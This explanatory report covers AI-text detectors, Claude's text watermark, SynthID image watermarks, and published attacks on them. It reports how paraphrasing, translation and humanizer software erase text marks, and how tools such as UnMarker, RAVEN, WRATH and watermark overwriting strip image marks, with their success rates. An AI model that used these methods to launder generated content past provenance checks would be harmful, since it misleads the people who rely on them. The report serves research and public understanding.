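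Lighter editing can also make detectors less accurate. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), Originality.ai was 96% accurate on articles written entirely by humans or entirely by AI. But it classified only 12% of human articles as human after the AI models Mistral or Gemma 3 had lightly polished them.

Some detectors report a percentage of AI text instead of a single verdict. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) describes a test in which Lucky Atamhenwan ran 81 essays through Turnitin, a program that many universities use. Turnitin flagged none of the fully human essays, but it tended to overstate small amounts of AI text and may have understated large ones. A teacher therefore can't use the percentage to tell light AI help from heavy use.

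### Writers working in a second language

In 2023, Stanford researchers ran 91 English test essays by Chinese students through seven detectors. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written, according to Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors ‘biased against non-native English speakers’* (2023). The same detectors were accurate on essays by American eighth-graders. Popular Science's *AI plagiarism detectors falsely flag non-native English speakers* traces the problem mainly to perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. Someone with a smaller English vocabulary writes more predictable sentences, which the early detectors treated as a sign of AI.

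Newer tests have not found this bias against people writing in English as a second language. Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero on nearly 7,500 applications, about half of them from before ChatGPT, and it wrongly flagged international applicants no more often than Americans. A 2026 study by Van Vlasselaer, Van Droogenbroeck and Spruyt tested four detectors on long papers that graduate students had written in English as a second language before 2019. Three of the detectors flagged none of the papers, according to *A flag is not a verdict* (2026), a training module on AI detection.

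Better training data probably explains much of the improvement. Abandoning perplexity can't fully explain it if GPTZero still uses it. The writers were also different, and applicants to a master's programme have time to revise their essays that students in a language test lack. Neither of the newer studies retested the original essays.

Second-language writers may still face more accusations because they have more reason to use AI. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* points out that academic journals expect polished English and that professional proofreading can be too expensive for many researchers. In Isley and colleagues' data for 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of the international applicants and 39% of the Americans. That programme prohibited AI, but where the rules allow help with language, the same tool would flag people who had followed them.

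Some of these accusations have led to formal complaints. In July 2025 the student complaints ombudsman for England and Wales published four cases about alleged AI misconduct. HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* reports that three of them involved international or second-language students, and that the ombudsman fully or partly upheld three of the complaints. In one, the university had never considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for a student writing in a second language.

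### Text rewritten to sound human

Several companies sell "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text so that detectors will classify it as human-written. Jabarian and Imas ran all their AI passages through one called StealthGPT. GPTZero then missed about half or more of them in most genres, and Originality.ai missed up to 21%. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) describe how Pangram had already trained a detector on humanized text, and they report that the detector also worked on text from humanizers missing from the training data.

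A year later, Karr and colleagues tried a different humanizer, Undetectable AI, and both detectors missed more than 96% of the rewritten AI abstracts. Pangram did no better than GPTZero. The type of text and the software versions differed from the earlier test, so it isn't clear why the results changed, but Pangram's resistance to one humanizer evidently doesn't extend to all of them. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the rewritten abstracts kept their meaning, which matters because a student who hands in a garbled essay may lose marks even if the detector misses it.

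AI text can evade detection without a special program. The news site Indicator found that Pangram often mistook AI text for human writing when it rhymed or repeated itself, and that slightly changing the word order in a short passage could reverse the result. In Epoch AI's test, where models imitated real authors, the detectors missed 24% to 29% of the scientific passages but 1% to 5% of the fiction.

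Practised readers detected one kind of disguised AI text better than software did. Russell and colleagues instructed o1-pro to avoid every clue on their experts' own list. The panel of five still caught all 30 of the resulting articles, while GPTZero caught 47% and Pangram's standard version 90%. Nobody has yet tested such a panel on text from the kind of commercial humanizer that defeated Pangram.

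### Estimating a share and accusing a person

Detectors are well suited to estimating how much of a large collection AI wrote, because the errors can largely be corrected for. With true positive rate T, false positive rate F and base rate b, the share of texts that the detector flags is

p = T × b + F × (1 − b)

which gives

b = (p − F) / (T − F)

In Isley and colleagues' study of applicants' essays, GPTZero flagged 29.4% of those from 2025 as AI-written with high confidence. It flagged only 0.1% to 0.3% of essays from before ChatGPT, which is a direct estimate of its false positive rate on this kind of writing. If GPTZero catches 95% of AI essays, the real share in 2025 was about 31%. If applicants' editing lowers that rate to 70%, the real share was about 42%. False positives this rare hardly affect the estimate, but missed AI text can make it much too low.

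The result also depends on the detector. Pangram flagged 23% of the same essays. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used GPTZero to check 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-generated, and GPTZero classified 108 of them as human-written. An exact percentage from one detector is therefore somewhat uncertain. The trend is more reliable, since both detectors found that AI use in the admissions essays roughly tripled between 2023 and 2025.

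These low error rates add up for a student who submits several essays, because one false flag is enough to put them under suspicion. Each applicant in Isley and colleagues' data had submitted five essays. Among those who applied before ChatGPT's release, GPTZero on its strictest setting wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.5% to 1.4% of applicants. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 50 to 140 of 10,000 honest students with five essays each. Counting "mixed" and lower-confidence verdicts raised GPTZero's rate to between 5% and 7%, and Pangram's rate with "mixed" verdicts was 6% to 12%. Students write far more than five essays in a degree, which gives each of them more chances of being wrongly flagged. When few students cheat, a larger share of the flags will be wrong.

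A university that punishes students based only on a detector's score would also punish the wrong conduct. A student who had AI polish their own argument has a high risk of being flagged, while one who had AI write everything and then used a good humanizer has almost none. Detectors' error rates also change as companies release and update models, often within a single semester, according to guidance from the University of Kentucky (2026).

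A flag can still be a good reason to look further. Karr and colleagues recommend checking drafts and revision histories and asking the author to explain the work. A score on its own may be enough where a mistake would do little harm, such as when choosing which product reviews a moderator should read first.

Honest writers can be suspected of using AI even when no detector is used. The programme that Isley and colleagues studied did not screen essays with a detector, but in the rating experiment its admissions officers gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for writing quality. GPTZero classified about a third of these suspected essays as not AI-written.

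## Claude's text watermark

Pangram, GPTZero and similar detectors judge a text by its style, whereas a watermark detector looks for a pattern that the model's maker hid in the words. Anthropic has watermarked Claude's text since August 2026 to comply with the EU's marking rules. It uses a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that Google has applied to its Gemini chatbot since 2024.

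Gemini's watermark attracted little controversy, but Claude's caused an outcry. *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know* (Bergmann, 2026) describes users cancelling their subscriptions and sharing tools meant to remove the mark. Many feared that any text Claude had helped write or edit would reveal that they had used it. Whether the watermark can be detected depends mostly on how many of the words Claude chose.

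### How the mark gets into the text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates how likely every possible token is, and a random number determines which of the plausible ones it writes. In Anthropic's example, "The weather today was cold and…" could continue with "grey" or "overcast" but is unlikely to continue with "sugary". The watermark changes only the source of the random number, so the probabilities stay the same.

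Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, set out the procedure:

1. The model calculates the probabilities for the next token as usual.
2. The software combines the last four tokens with a secret key to produce a seed, which is a number that looks random. The same four tokens and the same key always produce the same seed.
3. From the seed, the software gives each candidate token a score of 0 or 1 for every round of a tournament. To anyone without the key, these scores look like coin flips.
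4. The software draws contestants according to the model's probabilities, eight of them for a three-round tournament. A likely word can fill several of the eight places, while a very unlikely one usually gets none.
5. The contestants meet in pairs. In each pair, the token with the higher score for that round goes through, and chance breaks ties. The winner of the last round becomes the next token in the text.

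The software then repeats this process for the next token. Dathathri and colleagues used 30 rounds in most of their experiments. That many rounds would need more than a billion contestants, but the software can calculate the outcome without drawing them all. The software slowed a small Google model by less than 1%. It skips the watermark when the same four tokens have already occurred in a response, because the same seed would otherwise keep favouring the same words and the model could get stuck in a loop.

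Anthropic's version may differ in the details. According to *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an outside audit, the company does not disclose how many preceding tokens it uses, how many keys it has or when it skips marking.

### Why the text need not get worse

The tournament doesn't push the model towards odd words, as a single round with two contestants shows. Suppose "grey" has a probability of 60% and "overcast" 40%. Both contestants are "grey" 36% of the time and both are "overcast" 16% of the time. The other 48% of pairs contain one of each. Over many different seeds, each word scores higher equally often, so "grey" wins half of the mixed pairs. In total, "grey" wins 36% + 24% = 60% of the time, the same as its probability without a watermark.

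The guarantee holds only on average. A given key always favours the same candidates after the same four tokens. As a result, Dathathri and colleagues found, a model's answers to the same question became somewhat less varied, though someone who reads a single answer cannot notice this.

Google also tested the watermark on Gemini users. It sent a random share of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, and compared how often people clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Over about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, both well within chance. In a smaller test, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and had no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

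Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a crude measure and could miss a loss of quality that only a careful stylist would notice. But the two tests and the arithmetic all suggest that the watermark does not noticeably reduce quality. Anthropic says it saw no effect on Claude's writing in internal tests but gives no figures. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) notes that the company's assurances match what Google has published about its own system.

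Before the watermark, Claude already used a random number to choose between words like "grey" and "overcast". 404 Media objects that these are different words and that a human author might have many reasons to prefer one. This is true, but it is an objection to letting a language model choose the words at all.

### What the detector measures

To check a text, the detector needs the key but not the model. At each position it recomputes the seed from the preceding tokens and works out what scores the actual token would have received. It then averages all the scores:

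score of a text = (sum of the scores of all tokens in all rounds) / (number of rounds × number of tokens)

If the text was generated without the key, each score is effectively equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average is close to 0.5. The average is higher in marked text because tokens with a score of 1 won more of their pairs.

A person's writing style doesn't affect these coin flips. Someone who writes plain, predictable English in a second language is no more likely to match the key than a novelist is, whereas early style-based detectors often flagged such writers. The detector's operator can also calculate in advance how high a score chance would produce. This calculation assumes that the scores are independent. They aren't when a text repeats the same phrases, so the detector has to allow for repetition.

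A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much text this takes. Suppose that each word has only one score, and that the scores average 0.5 in unmarked text and 0.6 in marked text. The average of n coin flips typically differs from 0.5 by one standard error, which is

standard error = 0.5 / √n

For 100 words, the standard error is 0.05, so marked text with an average of 0.6 is 2 standard errors above the chance level of 0.5. For 400 words, the standard error is 0.025, so the same average is 4 standard errors above chance. If someone rewrites the 400 words so that only a quarter of the signal is left, the average falls to 0.525, just 1 standard error above chance. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text*, a post on a research group's blog, gives the calculation for several rounds, where the standard error also shrinks as the number of rounds increases.

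The detector needs a threshold of about 2.3 standard errors to limit false positives to 1% of unmarked texts. The last column of the table shows roughly how many texts of each kind it would flag at that threshold.

| Text | Words | Average score | Standard errors above chance | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free prose by the marked model | 100 | 0.6 | 2 | 37% |
| Free prose by the marked model | 400 | 0.6 | 4 | 96% |
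| Factual prose by the marked model, with half the words forced | 400 | 0.55 | 2 | 37% |
| Marked prose after rewriting that leaves a quarter of the signal | 400 | 0.525 | 1 | 9% |
| Human prose in which the model chose 20 words | 400 | 0.505 | 0.2 | 2% |
| Human prose | 400 | 0.5 | 0 | 1% |

Short passages are hard to judge because chance alone can easily produce an average near 0.6 in a few dozen words. Rewriting does more damage than it may seem to, because the evidence grows only with the square root of the text's length. A text that lost three quarters of its signal would need 6,400 words to be 4 standard errors above chance again.

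Factual text carries less of the mark because the model often has no real choice. Anthropic's example is "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…", where only "Mathematica" is right. Omidi, Dong and Wang (2026), in *On Google’s SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System*, give a formula for the average score a marked token can expect in a round:

expected score = (3 − C) / 4

C is the chance that two contestants in that round are the same token. If the model gives "grey" a 60% probability and "overcast" 40%, C in the first round is 0.52 and the expected score is 0.62. If the model is 95% sure of one word, C is at least 0.9 and the expected score is at most about 0.525. When the model is certain, C is 1 and the expected score is 0.5, the same as in unmarked text.

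The watermark is also weak in computer code, because changing one term may stop a program from working. It can survive where the wording is arbitrary, such as in the comments programmers leave for each other. It is weaker still in text that Claude has proofread. Even if Claude reprints the whole text, it copies nearly all the words from the person's draft and adds only the corrections.

The real system uses more scores per token than the example, which helps up to a point. Omidi and colleagues report that in the SynthID-Text paper's tests, the detector caught 85% of marked 400-token texts while wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked ones. The best earlier method caught 73%. Those texts came from Gemma 7B, a small Google model. Dathathri and colleagues point out that larger and more advanced models tend to vary less in their choice of next word, which leaves less room for a mark. Claude's texts may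 therefore have to be longer to be identified with the same certainty.

More rounds don't always improve detection. In late rounds, most of the surviving contestants are the same word, so their scores are close to random. Omidi and colleagues proved that when a detector takes a plain average of the scores, detection first improves and then worsens as the number of rounds grows. They also designed an attack that exploits this weakness. A second kind of detector calculates how probable the whole set of scores would be with and without a watermark. It does not get worse with extra rounds, but it needs more computing.

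### Paraphrase and translation

The mark can survive light editing but not a complete rewrite because of how the seed works. In Google's version, each score depends on a token and the four before it, so changing one word can spoil up to five scores. If someone changes one word in 20, about 77% of the scores survive, and the 400-word text in the example would still score about 3 standard errors above chance. A paraphrase that changes most phrases leaves very few runs of five tokens intact.

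Outside researchers have tested this on small models that they ran themselves, though none of the tests below used Claude's production detector. *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* (Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev, 2024) reports tests at ETH Zurich on a watermarked version of Meta's Llama 2. The researchers put texts of about 1,000 tokens through ordinary paraphrasing software and set the detector to flag only one unmarked text in 1,000. In more than 90% of attempts, the meaning survived and the detector no longer found the watermark.

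*Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a watermark that at first seems much more robust, but the test used 200 marked and 200 unmarked texts of 200 tokens each, and a model even smaller than ETH Zurich's.

| Change to the marked text | Marked texts detected | Unmarked texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
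| Synonyms, with a target of 30% of words | 98% | 0.5% |
| Synonyms, with a target of 70% of words | 82% | 3.5% |
| Paraphrase, three settings | 90–92% | 13–23% |
| Translation into another language and back, four languages | 68–76% | 3–23% |
| Pasting into ten times as much unmarked text | 99.5% | 53% |

The middle column looks good mainly because the detector flagged so many texts. Han and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best overall balance for each kind of change, which often meant flagging many unmarked texts too. After translation into Chinese and back, the detector flagged 67.5% of marked texts and 22.5% of unmarked ones. If 100 of 1,000 texts were marked, only about a quarter of its flags would be correct. Jovanović and colleagues held false positives at 0.1%, which is closer to what accusing a person would require, so their result is the better guide to serious use.

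The synonym test probably shows only that the mark survives a modest number of substitutions. Actually replacing 70% of the words at random would leave hardly any run of five tokens intact, so the mark should disappear. But Han and colleagues had a language model fill each gap with the most probable word, which may often have been the original.

Pasting marked text into a longer document dilutes the signal, even if the marked text itself is unchanged. In the simplified example, a 4,400-word document containing 400 marked words would score only 1.2 standard errors above chance. A detector that checked the document passage by passage could recover some of the signal, but each extra check adds another chance of a false positive.

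*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) asked whether such results could serve as evidence in court. Before any changes to the texts, the detector found the mark in only 59 SynthID texts, about 20% of those marked, and rated most of the rest "uncertain". After paraphrasing, it no longer found the mark in 58 of the 59. It also wrongly flagged 5.4% of unmarked texts. Han and colleagues had used the same research toolkit and detected every unaltered marked text with no false positives. The results evidently depend heavily on the text, settings and thresholds, so none of these figures can be assumed to apply to Claude.

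According to a GeekWire commentary on Claude's watermark, tests of similar schemes show that paraphrasing rarely erases the signal. Results from ETH Zurich suggest why those tests may not apply. Plain paraphrasing software removed two older watermarks in only 2% and 26% of attempts, but it removed SynthID-Text far more often. Jovanović and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the number of preceding tokens each scheme uses, which is four for SynthID-Text and fewer for the older schemes.

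The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka points out that removing the watermark may make the text worse, because someone without the key doesn't know which words carry it and has to change many of them. Anthropic adds that after a complete rewrite, it is arguable whether the text still counts as AI-generated. That is reasonable if a person did the rewriting. If another AI did it, the text is as machine-made as before but no longer carries Claude's watermark.

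### Forgery

Using four preceding tokens also makes the watermark harder to forge. Someone might forge it to make an abusive text appear to come from Claude, or to get a rival's honest work flagged. A forger without the key has to learn from marked examples which words the watermark tends to favour after which others, and there are far more four-token sequences than single tokens.

Jovanović and colleagues measured how often a forged text was both well written and detected as watermarked. Their forgeries succeeded more than 80% of the time against the older watermarks, but only 4% of the time against SynthID-Text, or 15% when the forger had collected three times as many marked examples. The second kind of detector, which weighs probabilities, brought the rate down to 5%. They hadn't adapted their attack to SynthID-Text, so a forger who did might succeed more often.

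The forged texts also contained statistical traces that a separate test could often detect, especially in longer texts. Someone who investigates a single important document therefore has a fair chance of discovering a forgery, but a school that checks thousands of essays automatically probably wouldn't run the extra test.

### Which Claude text carries the mark

Claude Fable 5.1, released by Anthropic in late August 2026, was among the first models to mark their text. Anthropic had promised to mark text from every model released after 2 August, starting at launch, and said it would add marking to older models over the following months. In September, according to *Watermark Claims Under Test*, the older models Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 were still unmarked in Anthropic's own products. By 8 November, Anthropic listed both as marked.

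Anthropic's November list covers 18 models. Fourteen mark text in the company's own products, mark text through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and attach signed metadata to files. Amazon's rollout was still unfinished for a few of them. For the other four, all older models, the list shows only one of these three kinds of marking. With Sonnet 4.6 specifically, text may lack a reliable mark if a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks words. Anthropic planned to cover all the older models by 2 December.

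Users can't switch the watermark off, and it applies worldwide. United Nations University says Anthropic chose to apply it globally and wasn't legally required to. Anthropic says it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit marking to one region.

The gradual rollout will make negative results hard to interpret for years, because Anthropic's list doesn't say when marking began for each older model. If an essay from October 2026 tests negative, Haiku 4.5 may still have written it. Bergmann expects OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and other companies that signed the EU's code to mark their text too, though they may use other methods.

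### Who can check a text

Most people can't test a text for Claude's watermark, since Anthropic's detector was still in private preview in November 2026. Law enforcement, independent researchers and educational organisations are among those that can apply for access. A university may therefore be able to test a student's work when the student it accuses cannot. Anthropic plans to widen access over time.

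AI companies have good reasons to guard their watermark keys and detectors closely. Anyone with the key could put a perfect mark on any text, and anyone with unlimited use of the detector could keep editing a text until the mark disappeared. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, explains this caution to a general audience.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from measuring how often the detector is wrong. A GeekWire commentary in August criticized Anthropic for publishing neither a false positive rate nor the number of words the detector needs. *Watermark Claims Under Test* reports an audit done without access to the detector. Without the key, outsiders can still find out whether a model marks its output at all. Jovanović and colleagues did this by sending many similar prompts to their own watermarked model and looking for a consistent bias in its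 word choices. This method can reveal that a company isn't marking output as promised, but it can't establish who wrote a particular essay.

*Watermarking* (2026) proposes that audits of such detectors set separate limits for wrongly attributing a text to the AI and for wrongly clearing it. Separate limits make sense because the two errors hurt different people. A student mainly needs protection from a false attribution, while an editor who buys articles may worry more about AI text that passes as human.

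### What a positive result proves

A positive result can show that Claude was probably involved, but not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited it. The result also doesn't reveal who used Claude, because the watermark contains no information about the user, their organisation or the conversation.

Critics argue that this makes the mark unfair to people who only wanted help with their own writing. GeekWire's commentary gives the example of someone who has Claude condense a memo they wrote and gets back marked text, even though every idea in it is their own. The law firm Holland & Hart similarly argues in *Claude Leaves a Mark* that a brief Claude drafted from scratch may carry the same type of signature as one that a lawyer wrote and sent to Claude only for grammar, style or translation.

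Anthropic replies that the watermark applies only to words Claude chooses. When Claude proofreads, nearly all the words are still the person's, so the text carries little or no watermark. Whether the watermark is detectable in the words Claude did choose depends on how long the text is and how heavily Claude edited it.

The arithmetic supports Anthropic for short texts with light corrections. In the simplified example, 20 words chosen by Claude in a 400-word letter raise the chance of a flag only from 1% to about 2%. But small traces add up in long documents. If Claude chose one word in ten of a 40,000-word dissertation, the average score would be only 0.51, which would still be 4 standard errors above chance, as strong a result as for a 400-word essay written entirely by Claude.

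Bergmann suggests that the strength of the mark might show how much of a text Claude wrote. An average of 0.51 looks different from 0.6, so a detector that reported the average and the length would be more informative than one that reported only yes or no. But a low average can mean that Claude lightly edited someone else's text, that it wrote factual prose in full, or that someone later rewrote its free prose, and the average alone doesn't show which.

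Anthropic's reply also doesn't cover summaries, translations and thorough rewrites, in which Claude chooses most or all of the words. The company confirms that Claude's translations carry the watermark for this reason. A student who wrote an essay in Chinese and had Claude translate it could test positive as clearly as one who had Claude write the whole essay, and the Chinese draft would be better evidence of who did the work than the watermark.

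## Watermarked images and attempts to remove the mark

The studies Ramos reviewed showed that most people can't reliably recognise an AI-generated picture by looking at it, but a hidden watermark can expose one that looks real. In mid-2026, an image circulated that seemed to show the American senator Mitch McConnell in distress in a hospital bed, covered in tubes. The image was easier to believe because McConnell had gone to hospital after an emergency call on 14 June and had hardly appeared in public since. According to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, the fact-checking site Snopes found Google's SynthID watermark in the image, even though people had been sharing it as a screenshot.

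If an AI-generated image still carries a watermark, whoever made it used a tool that adds the mark and evidently didn't manage to remove it. A growing number of methods can remove watermarks, and some can also add one to a real photograph.

### How an image carries an invisible mark

Claude's text watermark acts while the model is writing, but SynthID marks a picture after the image model has finished it. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's two neural networks. The encoder makes faint changes across a picture's pixels, leaving it looking almost identical. The decoder scores a picture, giving a higher score if the picture seems to contain the mark.

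Google DeepMind trains the two networks together by repeating four steps:

1. The encoder adds the mark to a training picture.
2. Software edits both the marked and the unmarked version at random, for example by cropping, rotating or compressing them.
3. The decoder judges which pictures carry the mark.
4. Training adjusts both networks so that the decoder makes fewer mistakes, while limiting how different a marked picture may look from the original.

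Put as a formula, training looks for the encoder and decoder with the lowest

average error = error on edited marked pictures + error on edited unmarked pictures

provided that the visible difference between a picture and its marked version is at most ε. The random edits make the mark durable, because the encoder learns to use changes that the decoder can still find after cropping or compression. A larger ε would allow a stronger mark, but people might see it. Hiding more information in the mark also makes it harder to keep the mark both durable and invisible. SynthID-O, the version that Google offers to partner companies, holds 136 bits, which can record such things as whose model made the picture.

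Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use one watermark for all its image models, including future ones. But marking always alters the picture slightly. Gowal and colleagues asked raters to look for visible flaws in 1,000 generated pictures and collected 10,000 ratings, half of them for marked versions. SynthID-O added fewer flaws than any other watermark they tested.

The detector also needs a threshold for the decoder's score. With a text watermark, the operator can calculate how often chance alone would produce a high score. With images this calculation can be misleading, because the bits that a decoder reads from an unmarked photograph don't behave like fair coin flips. Gowal and colleagues therefore compare a picture's score with those of n reference pictures that are known to be unmarked:

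p = (1 + number of reference pictures that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 9,999 reference pictures score at least as high as the picture being checked, p is 5 / 10,000, or 0.05%. A detector that flags a picture only when p is 0.1% or less will wrongly flag about one unmarked picture in 1,000, but only if the reference pictures resemble the ones people check. If a type of photograph is missing from the reference set, the detector could wrongly flag it much more often.

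### Everyday edits

To test whether a watermark survives editing, Gowal and colleagues marked 10,000 photographs and applied 30 kinds of edit, including colour filters, added noise and overlaid text. They set the detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked pictures.

| Edits | SynthID-O: marks found | Best rival: marks found |
|---|---|---|
| All 30, at random strength | 99.98% | 90.6% |
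| All 30, at full strength | 99.7% | 83.4% |
| Combinations of edits, at full strength | 98.1% | 56.0% |

Google tested its own product and chose the 30 edits, none of which was a deliberate attack. SynthID-O isn't the version that marks Google's own pictures. "Full strength" means the strongest setting that still leaves a usable picture with the same content. Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026) supports Google's claim about durability but adds that the watermark doesn't solve the problem of AI misinformation.

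### SynthID beyond Google

When Google launched SynthID for images in August 2023, Google DeepMind (2023) warned that it wasn't foolproof against extreme changes to a picture. For almost three years, it mainly identified pictures from Google's own tools. OpenAI adopted it in May 2026 and now adds SynthID and signed metadata to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and the interface it sells to developers. The chip maker Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao also use SynthID. Romero (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* that the detector will "soon" cover Apple's models.

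In May 2026, Google counted more than 100 billion images and videos with SynthID watermarks. By October, the figure was 180 billion (gen-ai.news, 2026, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*). Since August, Google has also let users remove the visible mark from their AI pictures (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). The invisible SynthID watermark remains, but viewers can find it only if they think to check.

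Checking for a watermark became much easier on 6 October 2026, when Google opened its SynthID Detector website to anyone who signs in. Rijo (2026) explains in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that "Watermark detected" means an AI model using SynthID probably generated or edited the file, while "Watermark not detected" means only that the detector found no clear signal. The site limits how many files a person can check each day and bans bulk checking by software.

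Until then, most people who wanted to check a picture had to ask Gemini, Google's chatbot, which sometimes got the result wrong. In January, The Intercept (2026) asked it several times about a doctored image that the White House had posted. Gemini first answered that the image contained signs of Google's AI and later that Google's AI had not made it. In July, *Warning* (Schenk, 2026) described how Gemini could repeat its result for the first file in a chat when a user uploaded different files afterwards. Google said that month that it had fixed the problem. In Schenk's case, the watermark may have been readable, and the mistake arose in how the chatbot handled the results. A website that shows the detector's result directly should avoid that kind of mistake.

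### Four ways to remove a mark

Most research on removing watermarks uses methods that scientists have published, since anyone can run those on their own computer. A useful baseline is Erasing the Invisible, a 2024 contest at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Contestants received 300 watermarked pictures in each of two tracks and had to remove the marks without spoiling the pictures. They knew the watermarking methods in only one track.

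*First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025) describes the entry that won both tracks of the challenge. After the attack, the detector found the watermark in only 3.7% of images when the team knew the watermarking method and in 4.3% when it didn't. An early version of the known-method attack left the mark detectable in 2.3% of images but damaged their colour and contrast. Repairing that damage raised the figure only to 3.7%.

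The second approach, a program called UnMarker from the University of Waterloo in Canada, looks for unusual patterns in how brightness varies across a picture and disturbs them. It works without knowledge of the watermark or access to a detector. The university's announcement, *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*, says UnMarker can remove any AI image watermark, but gives a success rate of more than 50% across several systems, including SynthID and Meta's Stable Signature. Malwarebytes reports that UnMarker cut the best detection rate to 43%.

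A detector that finds 43% of marks is nearly useless for showing that a picture is not AI-generated, but it would still catch many fakes, so "no defense" is too strong. If the detector is public, though, attackers can use it to check whether they have removed the mark. Daily limits on checks slow down someone with thousands of pictures much more than someone with a single fake photograph of a politician.

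A third approach is to add another watermark on top of the first. Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026), in *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, point out that a watermark encoder already makes invisible changes that affect a detector. They tested six watermarks as attacks against eight. For three of the eight, marking the picture again with the same method reduced detection to almost zero, with less than half the visible damage of the strongest earlier attacks. For two more, adding a different watermark, ZoDiac, also reduced detection to almost zero. For another two, no single added watermark cut the detection rate below 50%.

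An attacker may not know which watermark a picture carries. Bulychev and colleagues trained a program to identify the watermarking method from the picture alone, and it was right 88% to 95% of the time. Overwriting the identified watermark then reduced the share of hidden bits that the detector read correctly by between 25% and 48%. Guessing would get half the bits right, and some watermarks become unreadable once fewer than about 90% are right.

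A mark could also disappear by accident if someone edits a picture with another company's AI tool and that tool adds its own mark. Bulychev and colleagues cite earlier work in which different watermarks could often coexist in one picture, so the outcome probably depends on which two watermarks are involved. The researchers didn't test SynthID.

The fourth approach recreates the whole scene as if the camera had moved slightly. Three members of the winning contest team developed it, and Shamshad, Lukas and Nandakumar, in *RAVEN*, report tests on pictures made from 1,001 prompts. For six watermarks that work by shaping the picture as the model generates it, they compared how many marks a detector still found when it wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked pictures:

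| Change to the picture | Marks still found, on average |
|---|---|
| Blurring | 98% |
| Random cropping | 92% |
| Adding noise and having another image model restore the picture | 87% |
| UnMarker | 8% |
| RAVEN | 3% |

Simply passing a picture through another model therefore left most of these marks in place. The same treatment did more damage to eight other watermarks. Their detectors then read an average of only 72% of the hidden bits correctly. After RAVEN, the average fell to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

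RAVEN took about six seconds per picture on a powerful graphics chip, compared with about five minutes for UnMarker, and its pictures looked better when both methods removed the watermark equally well. RAVEN's picture doesn't exactly match the watermarked original because the viewpoint has shifted, which would matter to a photographer trying to preserve a particular shot but would matter little to someone who only needs a believable fake.

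### Tests on systems in actual use

Few of these experiments tested a watermark that a company uses in its products. Jiang, Hu and colleagues did so in *WRATH*, attacking Amazon's watermark along with six academic ones. Amazon lets the public check whether a picture carries its mark, so the researchers could see which edits the mark survived and work out which features of a picture were likely to contain it. They needed fewer than 100 checks and 1,000 marked pictures, which cost about $14.40 to generate.

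| Method | Systems in use | Research watermarks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest entry by Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues | None identified | Two in the known-method track | About 4% of marks still found in each track |
| UnMarker from the University of Waterloo | SynthID | Stable Signature and others | Worked more than 50% of the time |
| Second watermark by Bulychev and colleagues | None | Eight | Almost no marks found for five, at least 50% for two |
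| RAVEN by Shamshad, Lukas and Nandakumar | None | 14 | 3% of marks found for six, bits close to guesswork for eight |
| WRATH by Jiang and colleagues | Amazon's watermark | Six | Up to 95% of marks removed |

The last figure is the best result for any of the seven watermarks, so it may not be the result for Amazon's. Only UnMarker's developers report a removal rate that includes SynthID, and their "more than 50%" covers several systems at once. The near-perfect removal rates in the other rows therefore don't show how well SynthID would resist the same methods. Google's 99.7% doesn't either, because it comes from tests of ordinary edits.

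Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible and that they tried to make the most important attacks on Google's SynthID as difficult and expensive as they could. They trained it to survive some weaker programs that redraw a picture. They also note that Google can update the decoder at any time but can't change marks in pictures that people have already downloaded. If someone finds a weakness in the encoder, billions of older pictures will still have it.

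### Why invisible marks can be removed

An invisible watermark has to use details that people don't notice, so an attacker can change the same details unnoticed. Many watermarks are placed in fine texture and sharp edges because the eye is less sensitive to small changes there (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, *Hide&Seek*, 2026). Slight changes in the same places can remove such a mark. A watermark that alters broad shapes and areas of brightness is harder to remove, but also easier to see.

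An image watermark can be removed with changes that are no more noticeable than the mark itself. In a much simplified example, an encoder makes one pixel two steps brighter on a scale of 256 and its neighbour two steps darker, and reversing both changes erases the signal. But an attacker usually doesn't know the pattern and has to disturb much more of the picture. Until recently this often left it blurred or noisy, but image models have become good at filling in believable detail.

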